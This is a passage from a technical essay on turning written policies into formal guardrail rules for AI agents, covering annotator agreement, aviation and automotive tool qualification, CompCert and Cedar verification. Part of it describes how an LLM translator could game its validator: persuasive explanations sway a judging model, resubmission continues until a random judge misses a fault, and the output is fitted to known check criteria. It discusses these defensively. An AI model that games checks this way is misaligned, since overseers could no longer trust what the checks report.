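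These numbers are only indicative, because there were only three coders and the sections changed each week. They also compare how the rules look, and rules that look different can give the same verdicts. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. But some of the differences affected meaning. The Act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether a use is fair, and one of the three coders recorded the matters but not the obligation. One coder also merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, a preliminary experiment, likewise found considerable variation in how experts in law and in computer science encoded a statute.

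People agree more when the task is narrower. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Text2NGAC*, sorted 725 access-control sentences from documents about health records, conference management and course registration into four types of rule: permissions, prohibitions, assignments of people or resources to groups, and obligations, which make the system respond automatically to an event. An independent annotator then sorted the same sentences. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

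κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of sentences on which the two sets of labels agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Over the 724 sentences that both had labelled, κ was 0.84.

That average is high, but agreement ranged from 0.93 on one set of health-records sentences down to 0.70 on the conference-management sentences. For prohibitions it never fell below 0.87, while for obligations it ranged from 0.21 to 0.79. The 0.21 comes from a document with only six obligations, so a few sentences could have changed it a lot. The annotators also chose only the type of rule, and two people can agree that a sentence states a permission but disagree about who receives it or under what conditions.

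Scoring a translator by exact match with a human answer key can make a good translator look poor. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) describe a second system by the same group, in which the model's rules exactly matched the annotator's for between 30% and 64% of sentences. When the researchers compared the rules with the sentences themselves, without knowing which system had produced the rules, they judged the output faithful for 95.7% of sentences. Many of the mismatches were harmless, such as "appointment_detail" in one version and "appointment_details" in the other. A translator can also score well by matching an answer key that is itself wrong.

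### Correctness relative to a recorded interpretation

Encodings can differ because the text is ambiguous or because of plain error, and the two causes call for different remedies. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found both when they had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law. One provision, in the EU's AI Act, restricts systems that infer people's race from biometric data. In a test case about a system sold to the police, four models' rules prohibited it and four allowed it. The result depended on whether the rules treated the exception for law enforcement as standing alone or as applying only to lawfully acquired data. Commentators on the Act also disagree about the exception's scope.

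The other case concerned unfair contract terms. One model's rule required two conditions where either was enough, so it was wrong. Writing down "we read this as requiring both" would not have made it right. A recorded interpretation can settle a question that the text leaves open, but the text must allow that reading.

According to *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), only courts can give an authentic interpretation of legislation, and only of provisions that come up in a dispute, so some encodings may never have a true reference answer. A company can usually get an answer about its own policies, because somebody there has the authority to say what a clause means. That answer is worth recording because it may be a new decision about a case the policy's author never considered.

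An assurance claim can have two parts. The first is that a named person with authority over the policy has approved a particular reading of a particular version of the text. The second is that the constraint gives the same decision as that reading in every reachable state. A solver can check the second part if the reading is in a formal language, but no solver can establish the first.

Suppose the airline's policy had been a single careless sentence: customers may cancel if they booked within 24 hours, or the airline cancelled the flight, or they have insurance, and the insurance covers the reason. The final condition could apply to insured customers only, which gives P, or to everyone, which gives the moved bracket. Both readings allow seven cases and both forbid three. They disagree on the remaining six, where

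(B ∨ F) ∧ ¬C

is true (¬ means "not"). Acar and Goldweber call a formula of this kind the ambiguity residue, and it identifies the question to put to the policy's owner: can a customer who booked an hour ago cancel for a reason that the insurance doesn't cover? Until the owner answers, the airline can enforce the moved bracket, which is sufficient on either reading, and accept that it may be refusing people who have a right to cancel.

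Open texture is harder to record, because nobody can list in advance all the cases that might raise a doubt. The Australian coders marked vague terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgment" of a copyrighted work, with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. A guardrail could treat C the same way, automatically deciding cases where the reason is on an approved list and sending the customer with the sick dog to staff.

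## What tool qualification standards would ask of the translator

An airline that has settled what its cancellation policy means must still decide how far to trust the translator that writes the rule. Aircraft manufacturers make the same decision whenever a program writes or checks part of their flight software. They use a process called tool qualification, which produces the evidence a safety standard requires before engineers may rely on a tool's output without fully checking it. Makers of cars, industrial equipment and railway systems have similar procedures. None of these standards applies to a help-desk guardrail, but they show what evidence safety engineers expect, and engineers can gather only part of it for a language model.

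### When a tool needs qualification

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. It lists objectives that a project must meet, such as showing that the source code matches the design. A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator, the FAA, accepts both as one way to show compliance. The European regulator, EASA, gives largely the same guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

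Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. FAS's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper from a user group for these standards, gives the compiler as an example of a tool that usually doesn't need qualification. A compiler produces the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs, so a bug in it could be disastrous. Projects still use unqualified compilers because they test the compiled program.

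Under an FAA order on software approval (FAA, 2003), a tool needs qualification only if it can insert an error or miss one, its output will not be verified, and the project will use that output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives. The FAA wrote the order for DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, but the principle is the same in DO-178C.

Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how a project uses it. A code generator needs it if engineers install the generated code without review, but not if they check all of the code against the design. Each approval covers only one system. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that a second project can reuse much of the evidence, but the qualification does not carry over automatically.

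### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts tools by the damage that a fault in them could do. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells test tools, sets out the three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and engineers use its result to justify dropping or reducing other checks or development steps.
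- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, and engineers rely on it only for the check it performs.

A program that searches source code for possible overflows meets criterion 3 if engineers use it only to replace searching by hand. It meets criterion 2 if they also reduce testing because the program found no overflows.

Each piece of airborne software has a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. The level and the criterion together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the most demanding.

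| Tool meets | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the FAA's order, a tool that only checks gets easier treatment because it can only miss errors that the development process has already introduced, while a code generator can introduce errors into the aircraft by itself.

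FAS counts 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5. According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the flight software. The generator's developers trace its requirements through its design, code and tests, and measure how much of its code the tests exercise. The tools they use for this may need qualification too.

At TQL-5, the tool can remain a black box. Its user documents what the tool must do in this project, tests that it does so in the environment where they will use it, records the exact version, and analyses its known problems. TQL-4 adds documentation of every function in the tool, including those the project does not need, and verification that the tool matches this documentation.

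Few code generators reach the higher levels. A research report for the FAA, based partly on industry surveys from 2002 to 2004, found that companies had qualified only very simple development tools or selected functions of larger ones. The qualified generators produced plain sequences of calls to library routines that engineers had coded and fully verified by hand, and these generators were required to produce no code if something went wrong. Companies had used many larger commercial tools on certified projects without qualifying them.

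### Cars, factories and railways

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, rates each use of a tool on two scales. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into safety-related work or fail to detect one, and TI1 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the surrounding process is very likely to prevent or catch a malfunction, TD2 if the likelihood is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

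The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL), which represents how much confidence in the tool is required rather than how much has been established. TI1 always gives TCL1. With TI2, the three detection ratings give TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification.

For the other two levels, ISO 26262-8 lists four methods: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. It recommends the first two more strongly for less hazardous functions and the last two more strongly for more hazardous ones. The preference changes at a lower level of hazard for TCL3 than for TCL2.

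IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts tools into three classes by what they produce. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the running program. T2 tools, such as test and analysis programs, can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce something that ends up directly or indirectly in the program. Engineers must assess how far they rely on any T2 or T3 tool and how it might fail. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence from past use or validation that it conforms to its specification. Without that evidence, they must control the effects of the tool's faults. The railway software standard EN 50128 and its successor, EN 50716, use the same three classes.

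### The same translator, unchecked and checked

Suppose the airline's translator consists of one version of a language model, a fixed prompt, and installation software. In the first arrangement, the model reads the cancellation policy and writes a rule, and the software installs the rule without anyone comparing it with the policy.

The rule becomes part of the guardrail, so the translator meets criterion 1. Its qualification level depends on the harm a wrong rule could do. Undeserved refunds would probably not rank above level D, which gives TQL-4. If the guardrail controlled an agent that orders medication for patients, the closest equivalent might be level A, and the translator would need TQL-1. In the automotive scheme, the translator is rated TI2 and TD3, which together give TCL3, and in the industrial scheme it is a T3 tool.

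In the second arrangement, an independent validator compares every candidate rule with the policy text and rejects any that differ. The translator then needs no qualification under DO-178C. Under ISO 26262, it could drop to TCL1 if the validator is very likely to catch the translator's errors. If the validator catches only some of them, the error-detection rating would be TD2 and the translator would stay at TCL2.

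| Scheme | Translator, unchecked | Translator, checked | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | none | TQL-5, or TQL-4 in some uses at levels A and B |
| ISO 26262-8 | TCL3 | TCL1 | up to TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 | T3 | T3, with the validator controlling its faults | T2 |

The validator now does the comparison a person would otherwise do. It can miss an error but cannot insert one, so it meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 at every software level. If the airline also used the validator's approval to justify skipping tests of the installed guardrail, the validator would meet criterion 2 and need TQL-4 at levels A and B. In either case it has to satisfy far fewer objectives than a translator at TQL-1. ISO 26262 does not set a lower requirement for validators, because it treats missing an error like inserting one. If nothing else would catch the validator's mistakes, it takes over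 the translator's TCL3 classification.

The validator gets the lighter treatment only if it cannot change the rule. The FAA's order gives the example of a tool that adds measuring code to a program for testing and removes it afterwards. Although engineers use it for testing, it doesn't count as a verification tool because it could damage the program. A validator that moved a misplaced bracket itself wouldn't count as one either, for the same reason. AutoCedar's solver avoids this problem because only the model rewrites the rules.

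### What the validator has to prove

Pothon summarises DO-330's advice for projects where a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one. The checking tool must cover every objective that applies to the output and run under suitable conditions. No single error should affect both tools, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checking tool.

Many of the checks in current translators would fail these standards because they cover too little. Neither Mondl and colleagues' hard critic nor AgentCore's solver compares a rule with the policy text, so someone would still have to make that comparison.

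A second language model can make the comparison, but both models may make the same errors. To reduce this risk, Pothon suggests separate teams, separate development processes or dissimilar techniques, and notes that even a shared software library can be a problem. Language models from different companies have separate teams, but they may still misread a sentence in the same way because they were trained on similar text. Pothon also notes in *Dissimilar tools* that the standards give no guidance on whether two different unqualified tools can replace a qualified one, and that certification authorities may decide this differently.

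A translator that explains its rule to a judging model could also interfere with the verdict, since a persuasive explanation might sway the judge. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) cites research in which the presentation of a code change systematically swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who kept revising the presentation got past the reviewer in every case tested. An airline could reduce this risk by showing the judge only the rule and the policy text.

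Zinovyeva and colleagues built a coding assistant for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO that includes a checking tool developers can run themselves. They argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". In a two-week pilot with nine developers, the checking tool was the most used part of the assistant, and developers also ran it on code they had written themselves.

Their evaluation also shows how a validator can mislead. Generated C code scored better on the automated checks than production code by the company's engineers, but the researchers don't conclude that the generated code was better. The checkers match simple textual patterns, and the models' prompts included the same rules. A translator with access to its validator's exact criteria may likewise learn to satisfy them without translating the policy correctly.

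When the validator compares formulas, the part that needs qualification can be smaller. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, written for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated making model checkers, which search a design's possible behaviours for violations, output proofs of their answers. Engineers could then qualify a separate proof checker instead of the model checker. A solver that compares two rules could also output a proof, but the comparison with the English text would still be missing.

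An unreliable generator can work well if its output is strictly checked. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Java code for two robots and the safety controller of an underwater vehicle. Other software extracted formal models from the code, three verification programs checked them, and any failures were turned into instructions for the language model's next attempt. All 15 runs ended with code that passed verification, whereas none of 30 single attempts did. The researchers present this as a step toward certification. An assessor would also have to examine the extraction software, because the verification programs check only the models it extracts. The researchers also wrote the requirements for each system in structured form, with 23 for the simplest and 81 for the most complex. A policy translator has to do that kind of work itself.

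### Which demands a language model can meet

Meeting some of the demands mostly takes discipline. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about the program-verification tool of that name, lists what DO-330 would require of the tool's developers: a document stating what the tool does and where its coverage ends, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and control over which version engineers use.

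An airline could prepare all of this for a translator. The operational requirements might state which policy documents the translator accepts, which vocabulary its rules may use, and how it reports a clause it cannot express. The version record would need to include the prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software as well as the model. Such a record is easier to maintain with downloaded weights than with a hosted model, which its provider may alter or withdraw.

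*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that safety standards require every new version of a tool to be requalified, which is slow and costly, while language models change quickly. *ESBMC* describes the same problem for a conventional tool under active development.

The airline could also validate the translator in a defined use by giving it sample policies for which people have already approved reference rules. If the operational requirement is that every rule must match its policy, AutoCedar would not qualify, because it failed in 22 of 200 cases. It would pass if the airline changed the requirement to "at least 85% of rules match", but each new rule would still need checking.

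The list of known errors is a problem even at TQL-5. A compiler's bug list can identify the construct that triggers a fault, so engineers can avoid it. A language model's known errors are less specific. The list could include the dropped qualifiers that Datla and colleagues found, but models also handle many sentences with qualifiers correctly, so engineers can't use the list to predict which sentence in the next policy will go wrong. The same problem applies equally to a judging model.

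The demands at the higher levels are harder to apply to a language model. Pothon explains that the requirements for a code generator contain every rule it uses to turn a design into code. Reviewers check those rules, and tests check that the generator follows them. Nobody has a complete set of rules for turning English policies into Cedar, and no identifiable part of a language model handles "or" or "unless". Engineers could trace requirements into the software around the model, but the policy is interpreted inside the model.

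Structural test coverage, by contrast, would be too easy to achieve. At the strictest level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, a criterion known as MC/DC. This works for ordinary programs because different inputs trigger different branches. A language model performs largely the same calculations on any text, so a handful of prompts could execute nearly all of its code. Testers would therefore learn almost nothing from the coverage figure about how the model translates policies.

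A translator of this kind would probably fail to qualify even at TQL-4, which requires a description of every function in the tool. Criterion 1 always requires TQL-4 or stricter, so the aviation scheme would almost never allow a language model's rules to be installed unchecked, even at level D. A judging model used as a validator has a better chance of qualifying at TQL-5, which doesn't require an explanation of how the tool works, but its user would still have to show that it catches the errors it is meant to catch.

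### Whether nondeterminism matters

Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same policy can produce different rules on different runs. DO-178B allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which it defined as tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

Under the FAA order's looser reading, a tool can count as deterministic if every output it might give for an input is correct. For example, one run might produce B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C) and another (C ∧ I) ∨ F ∨ B, which are equivalent rules. The order does not extend this reading to tools that affect the final program loaded onto the aircraft, and an unchecked translator would be the closest counterpart to those tools.

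Others reject the looser reading. The FAA's research report uses the strict definition, under which one input gives exactly one output, although companies told the researchers they didn't know how to demonstrate this. Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues (2021), in *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools*, also consider determinism a prerequisite, because tests may be unable to reach every part of a nondeterministic program.

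Randomness in the translator does little harm if every rule goes through a good validator, because the guardrail applies one stored rule regardless of what another run would have produced. Randomness matters more when the evidence comes from tests of the translator, because the translator can produce a correct rule during testing and a wrong one at installation.

The airline could remove most of the randomness by keeping the software unchanged and always taking the model's most probable next word. But the translator could then make the same mistake every time, such as the moved bracket. Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. If the airline rewords one clause of the policy, the model may translate the policy differently in a way that nobody predicted.

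Randomness is more dangerous in the validator. Suppose a judging model overlooks a particular fault in one run out of ten, and the translator may resubmit the same faulty rule until it passes. If the runs are independent, the chance that the fault gets through within ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Automatic repair loops come close to this situation, since they send candidates back to the same judge until it reports no more problems. Limiting the attempts would help, as would a final check that is not used in the loop.

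### What regulators have said about AI tools

Aviation and automotive bodies have concentrated on AI that runs in the finished product. EASA's first rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A draft third issue of EASA's concept paper extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

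An AI translator for policies or requirements raises a different question because it does its work before the product operates. EASA appears to treat this as a separate task. Waller's November 2025 slide presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as its own item alongside the rulemaking in the programme for 2024 to 2027.

The industry standards have a similar focus. SAE, a US-based engineering society, and EUROCAE have been developing ARP6983/ED-324 for aviation products that contain machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in safety-related vehicle systems. The development tools it covers are those that engineers use to build an AI system, not AI systems that do engineering work.

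Language-model translators therefore fall under rules written before they existed. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* calls for regulators and AI experts to adapt the standards together, for example by requiring software to monitor a model's uncertainty as it generates code. Such monitoring could flag uncertain translations for review, but it would miss a clause that the model mistranslates with high confidence. A project under DO-178C can already use a language model if it verifies the output as thoroughly as it would verify a person's work.

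### Process and correctness

One objection to tool qualification is that it certifies how people built and tested a tool, and a carefully built tool can still be wrong. Under the FAA's order, the goal is for the tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent to" that of the work it replaces. The reasoning that connects the paperwork to this confidence is rarely written down. SoS-VO's *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*, a set of slides comparing the aviation, industrial and automotive rules, describes the argument behind such requirements as "typically implicit".

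In the standards' defence, the evidence they require at TQL-5 consists mainly of tests showing that the tool does its job where people will use it, rather than evidence about process. For a conventional generator, process evidence is also informative, because a reviewer who corrects one translation rule corrects every output that depends on it. Proving a tool correct does not make the other evidence unnecessary. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, still went through tool qualification for industrial use.

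This defence is weaker for a language model, because good records of its training would not reveal which clause of a policy it will misread. Most of the confidence has to come from testing and from checking each output. The comparative goal is still useful for judging a validator if the airline knows how well its own staff do the same work. Pothon describes a gradual route in which a project qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5, keeps its other checks, and later drops some of them if they never find anything. The airline could have reviewers and the validator examine the same rules separately for a few months. It would also need to plant some faulty rules, because a month without discoveries might otherwise mean only that both had missed the same errors.

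## Verified compilers and the part of the translation that can be proved

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. People trust most compilers because of testing and long use, but for a few, researchers have proved that every translation is correct. A proof of that kind can't cover the whole process of turning policy text into a decision, but it can cover the last step, from a formal rule to its enforcement.

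### What CompCert proves

CompCert compiles a large subset of the programming language C. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, explains why safety engineers want a proof that the compiler is correct. They may spend years proving that a program's source code is safe, but one compiler bug can make the running program behave differently from its source code.

Let S be a source program, T the compiled program, and x an observable behaviour, which consists of a run's inputs and outputs and whether the run ends. S ⇓ x means that S can behave in the way x describes. Whenever the compiler accepts S and outputs T, the theorem guarantees that

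S is safe ⇒ for every x, (T ⇓ x ⇒ S ⇓ x).

In words, the compiled program does only what the source program could have done. The theorem applies only if S is safe, meaning that no run of S can reach an undefined operation, such as a division by zero.

The inner implication runs only one way because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. T is therefore sufficient for S, just as a guardrail rule can be sufficient for a policy. The theorem also has a similar trivial solution. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program satisfies it, so users still need tests to find out whether CompCert accepts the programs they care about.

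Leroy first proves the opposite implication, that T can do whatever a safe S does, because that proof can follow S one step at a time. Since the assembly code has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, it can't have any behaviour that S lacks, which proves the theorem. The theorem implies that if every behaviour of S meets some specification, so does every behaviour of T.

The proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, checks the proof. Leroy wrote most of the compiler in Coq's own language, so the theorem is about the compiler's code and not a simplified description of it. A small program inside Coq, called the kernel, checks every step of the finished proof, so any search method can be used to find it.

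### Bugs in ordinary compilers and in CompCert

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) measured how often ordinary compilers go wrong. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should output, so the researchers compile it with several compilers and compare the results. Their poster, *Finding Compiler Bugs with Random Testing*, calls this voting. In one example, a program sets a variable to 1, changes it to 0 through a pointer, and copies it onto itself. It should print 0, but the version compiled with GCC, a widely used free compiler, printed 1.

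Voting among compilers works only when the language allows a single result for the program. Two correct compilers may produce different results for a program that depends on undefined or unspecified behaviour, so Csmith generates programs that avoid both. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

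CompCert has had bugs too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the parts that users must trust without proof and where the known bugs were. None were in the proved parts, and most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands some instructions into several and prints the result as assembly text.

| Trusted part | Example of a fault |
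|---|---|
| Reading C source and giving it a formal meaning | One program reserved 3 bytes for an array where the C standard requires 4 |
| Expanding instructions | A faulty test in the code for copying memory silently produced wrong programs on four types of processor |
| Printing assembly text | A variant of CompCert printed "and" where it meant "nand" (not-and) |
| Coq's kernel, and the tool that turns Coq code into a runnable program | No known case of wrong compiled code |

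Coq has averaged about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that such a bug would accidentally allow a false theorem about CompCert to be proved. They suggest that academics pay too much attention to the proof assistant's foundations and too little to systematically testing the dull code at the end of the chain.

The theorem also stops at assembly code, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into the final program. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, generates machine code directly, so its proof extends further. Errors can still occur where the proof ends. CakeML once mishandled the size limits on certain instructions for one processor, and early versions of CompCert made a similar mistake for another.

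### CompCert in a nuclear safety system

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome uses CompCert in software that can shut down a reactor. Engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks, such as adders and switches. A generator turns the diagram into C, which CompCert then compiles.

The generator has no correctness proof, so a separate program compares each diagram with the C code before compilation. It matches every block and connection, and checks that each block runs after the blocks that feed it. It shares no source code with the generator. An earlier nuclear project that used CompCert also checked the executable for errors introduced by the assembler or linker.

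Berard and Kreckel also reduced CompCert's trusted base. The code compiled from the diagrams spent a lot of time copying memory, and CompCert expanded those copies in the same unproved code where Monniaux and Boulmé had recorded the fault on four types of processor. Berard and Kreckel moved most of the expansion into a proved step, leaving a much simpler unproved one. Together with a small change to the generator, this made the affected routines run 1.9 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet added the change to the product.

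Even with the whole chain checked, they expect that the complete safety system will still need comprehensive testing. The chain starts from a diagram with an exact meaning, and it can preserve that meaning perfectly even if the engineers have drawn the wrong diagram.

### Why the theorem cannot be stated for policy text

Leroy's definitions assume that the source and target languages both have a formal semantics. Without one for the source language, "S ⇓ x" is undefined and the theorem cannot be stated.

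For a policy translator, the theorem would have to guarantee mutual entailment. For every policy document D and every rule R, if the translator accepts D and outputs R, then

for every state s, (R allows s ⇔ D permits s).

"R allows s" has an exact definition if the rules R are written in Cedar or Lean, but "D permits s" does not, because no mathematical function takes an arbitrary English document D and a state s and returns the right verdict. The theorem would need such a function to cover every document that anybody might write, and without one there is no proposition to prove. Compiler verification does not have this problem. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can settle every case, but the question has an exact meaning, so people can prove the answer for a particular compiler.

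A researcher could define the missing function by assigning each document a formula as its meaning, but that assignment would itself be a translator, and the theorem would show only that two translators agree. The researcher could instead define "permits" as whatever a certain judging model answers. The theorem would then have a meaning, but it would be about that model's answers, which can differ from what the policy's owner intended.

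CompCert also depends on prose, because the C standard is an English document and CompCert's formal semantics is its developers' reading of it. The array with 3 bytes instead of 4 came from a misreading of the standard's rules about which variable a name refers to. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4. Heiser argues against compiling seL4 with CompCert, partly because CompCert's assumptions about C might differ from those in seL4's proofs.

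No proof covers the step from English to a formal definition. But developers formalise C once, and that gives every C program an exact meaning. Thousands of programs test the formalisation, and a correction to it benefits all of them. An airline's cancellation policy has its own terms and exceptions, so formalising it settles very little about the baggage policy, let alone another company's policies.

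### From a Cedar rule to an allowed or refused call

Once a rule is in a language with a formal semantics, the software that applies it can be verified much as a compiler can. Cedar is the best-documented case among the languages that current translators produce. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar's main components, a short model in Lean that serves as the specification and the production code in Rust.

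The Lean model covers the evaluator, which decides whether one rule applies to a request; the authoriser, which combines the results into a decision; and the validator, which checks rules against the declared vocabulary before anyone uses them. It takes 1,673 lines, against about 11,600 lines of Rust for the same components. Another 5,714 lines of Lean prove these properties of the model:

- If any prohibition applies, Cedar denies the request.
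- If no permission applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permission applied to it.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
- Cedar can save time by evaluating only the rules relevant to a request, without changing the decision.
- A rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as reading a field that doesn't exist.
- Every function finishes.

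The property about type errors took the most work to prove, and it matters a lot for a guardrail because Cedar ignores any rule that fails during evaluation. Suppose an airline forbids the cancellation of partly flown trips, and its rule reads a field that some booking records lack. For those bookings, Cedar would silently ignore the prohibition, and a general permission to cancel would allow the call. The proof shows that this cannot happen with validated rules, provided that requests and records match the declared vocabulary.

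These proofs cover the Lean version, not the Rust code. AWS could have translated the Lean version automatically to C and run that in production, but the team expected it to be hard to debug and to lack useful libraries. Tools for proving Rust code correct could not yet handle the whole engine. The team therefore uses differential random testing, in which a program generates millions of combinations of rules, data and requests, runs both versions on each, and reports any disagreement. They also test some properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether a rule stays the same when the software prints it and reads it back. Each test runs for six hours a day.

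| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving properties of the validator | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean authorisers | 6 |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean validators | 4 |
| Printing or formatting rules and reading them back | 8 |
| Checking that validated rules cause no type errors | 3 |

The proofs and the tests found different bugs. One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which random testing had missed because they are extremely rare. The comparisons exposed mistakes in the specification as well as in the production code. For example, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an internet address.

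Another disagreement came from a feature that returned the size of a piece of text. The two versions counted different units, which give different totals for accented letters and emoji. Neither was simply wrong, since "size" could mean either, and the team dropped the feature before release because it would confuse users. Policy text causes problems through the same kind of ambiguity, and the team found this one only because they had formalised "size" twice.

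Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. The most worrying for access control was a mistake in the Rust version of the operator that checks whether one thing belongs to another, such as a user to a group. The random inputs never triggered it. The evidence that Cedar's production engine matches its model is therefore strong but weaker than CompCert's theorem, which applies to the compiler's own code.

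### Comparing two Cedar policies

AutoCedar relies on solver comparisons, which use a program that translates Cedar policies into formulas. Disselkoen and colleagues designed the encoding so that the solver can always reach an answer and the answer holds for the original policies. The result still depends on the translation program and the solver being correct, although Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that they verified the translation program.

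Suppose the airline has approved the rule B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C), and an engineer splits it into three permissions: one for recent bookings, one for flights the airline cancelled, and one for insured customers with a covered reason. The solver can confirm that the new version is equivalent to the approved rule.

This makes it safe to reorganise or speed up a rule after approval. But if the airline had approved B ∨ F ∨ I by mistake, the solver would still confirm that any equivalent version matched the approved rule.

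### Specifications and proofs written by a language model

In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the proofs as well as the translation. For each rule in a policy, the model writes three things in Lean: a specification of what the rule requires, a function that checks it, and a proof that the function accepts a case exactly when the specification holds. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again. A person then compares only the specification with the policy text and doesn't need to read the checking function.

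In one example, a shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The specification states that condition, the function computes it, and the proof shows that they agree for every input. For a rule this simple, the function and the specification are nearly the same formula, so the proof saves the reviewer little work. The proof helps more when the two look different, as with a limit on transfers. The limit is easy to specify as a statement about all earlier events, but an efficient program might keep a running count, and a reviewer could easily miss a mistake in when the count resets.

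Bhat and colleagues tested the method on 114 telecom tasks from τ²-Bench with an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the agent. The agent succeeded in 32.2% of attempts without checks, 83.8% with the proved Lean checks, and 87.7% with hand-validated Python checks. Both sets included extra checks derived from sample runs and individual tasks. With checks based on the policy text alone, the success rate was 42.1%. The high scores therefore show that the proved checks are usable, but they don't measure how faithfully the model translated the policy.

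One of the extra checks shows how a faithful translation can fail a benchmark. The telecom policy allowed customers to add "at most 2GB" of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2GB. The researchers found such gaps by inspecting runs on ten training tasks. They then changed the policy text and regenerated the checks, without editing the generated code by hand. No proof about the translation could have revealed the gap, because the policy text itself did not match the benchmark.

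The proofs also don't cover the facts that the functions receive. When a fact is missing, an interwhen check returns "unknown" and the agent continues, whereas Sankar and colleagues' Lean guardrail refuses the call. Missing facts were rare in the experiments, where the software made no errors in reading 14,587 tool calls and a small model made none in extracting 398 values from customers' messages. But letting the agent continue when a fact is missing would be a poor default for a guardrail that protects payments.

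### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Suppose the model misreads the airline's policy and writes this specification:

Allowed ⇔ (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C.

It then writes a function that refuses the call if C is false and otherwise allows it if B, F or I is true. The function matches the specification in all sixteen cases, so Lean accepts the proof. The proof is correct, but the function still wrongly blocks the call in all six cases where the moved bracket gives the wrong result, because the theorem covers only the function and the specification, not the airline's paragraph.

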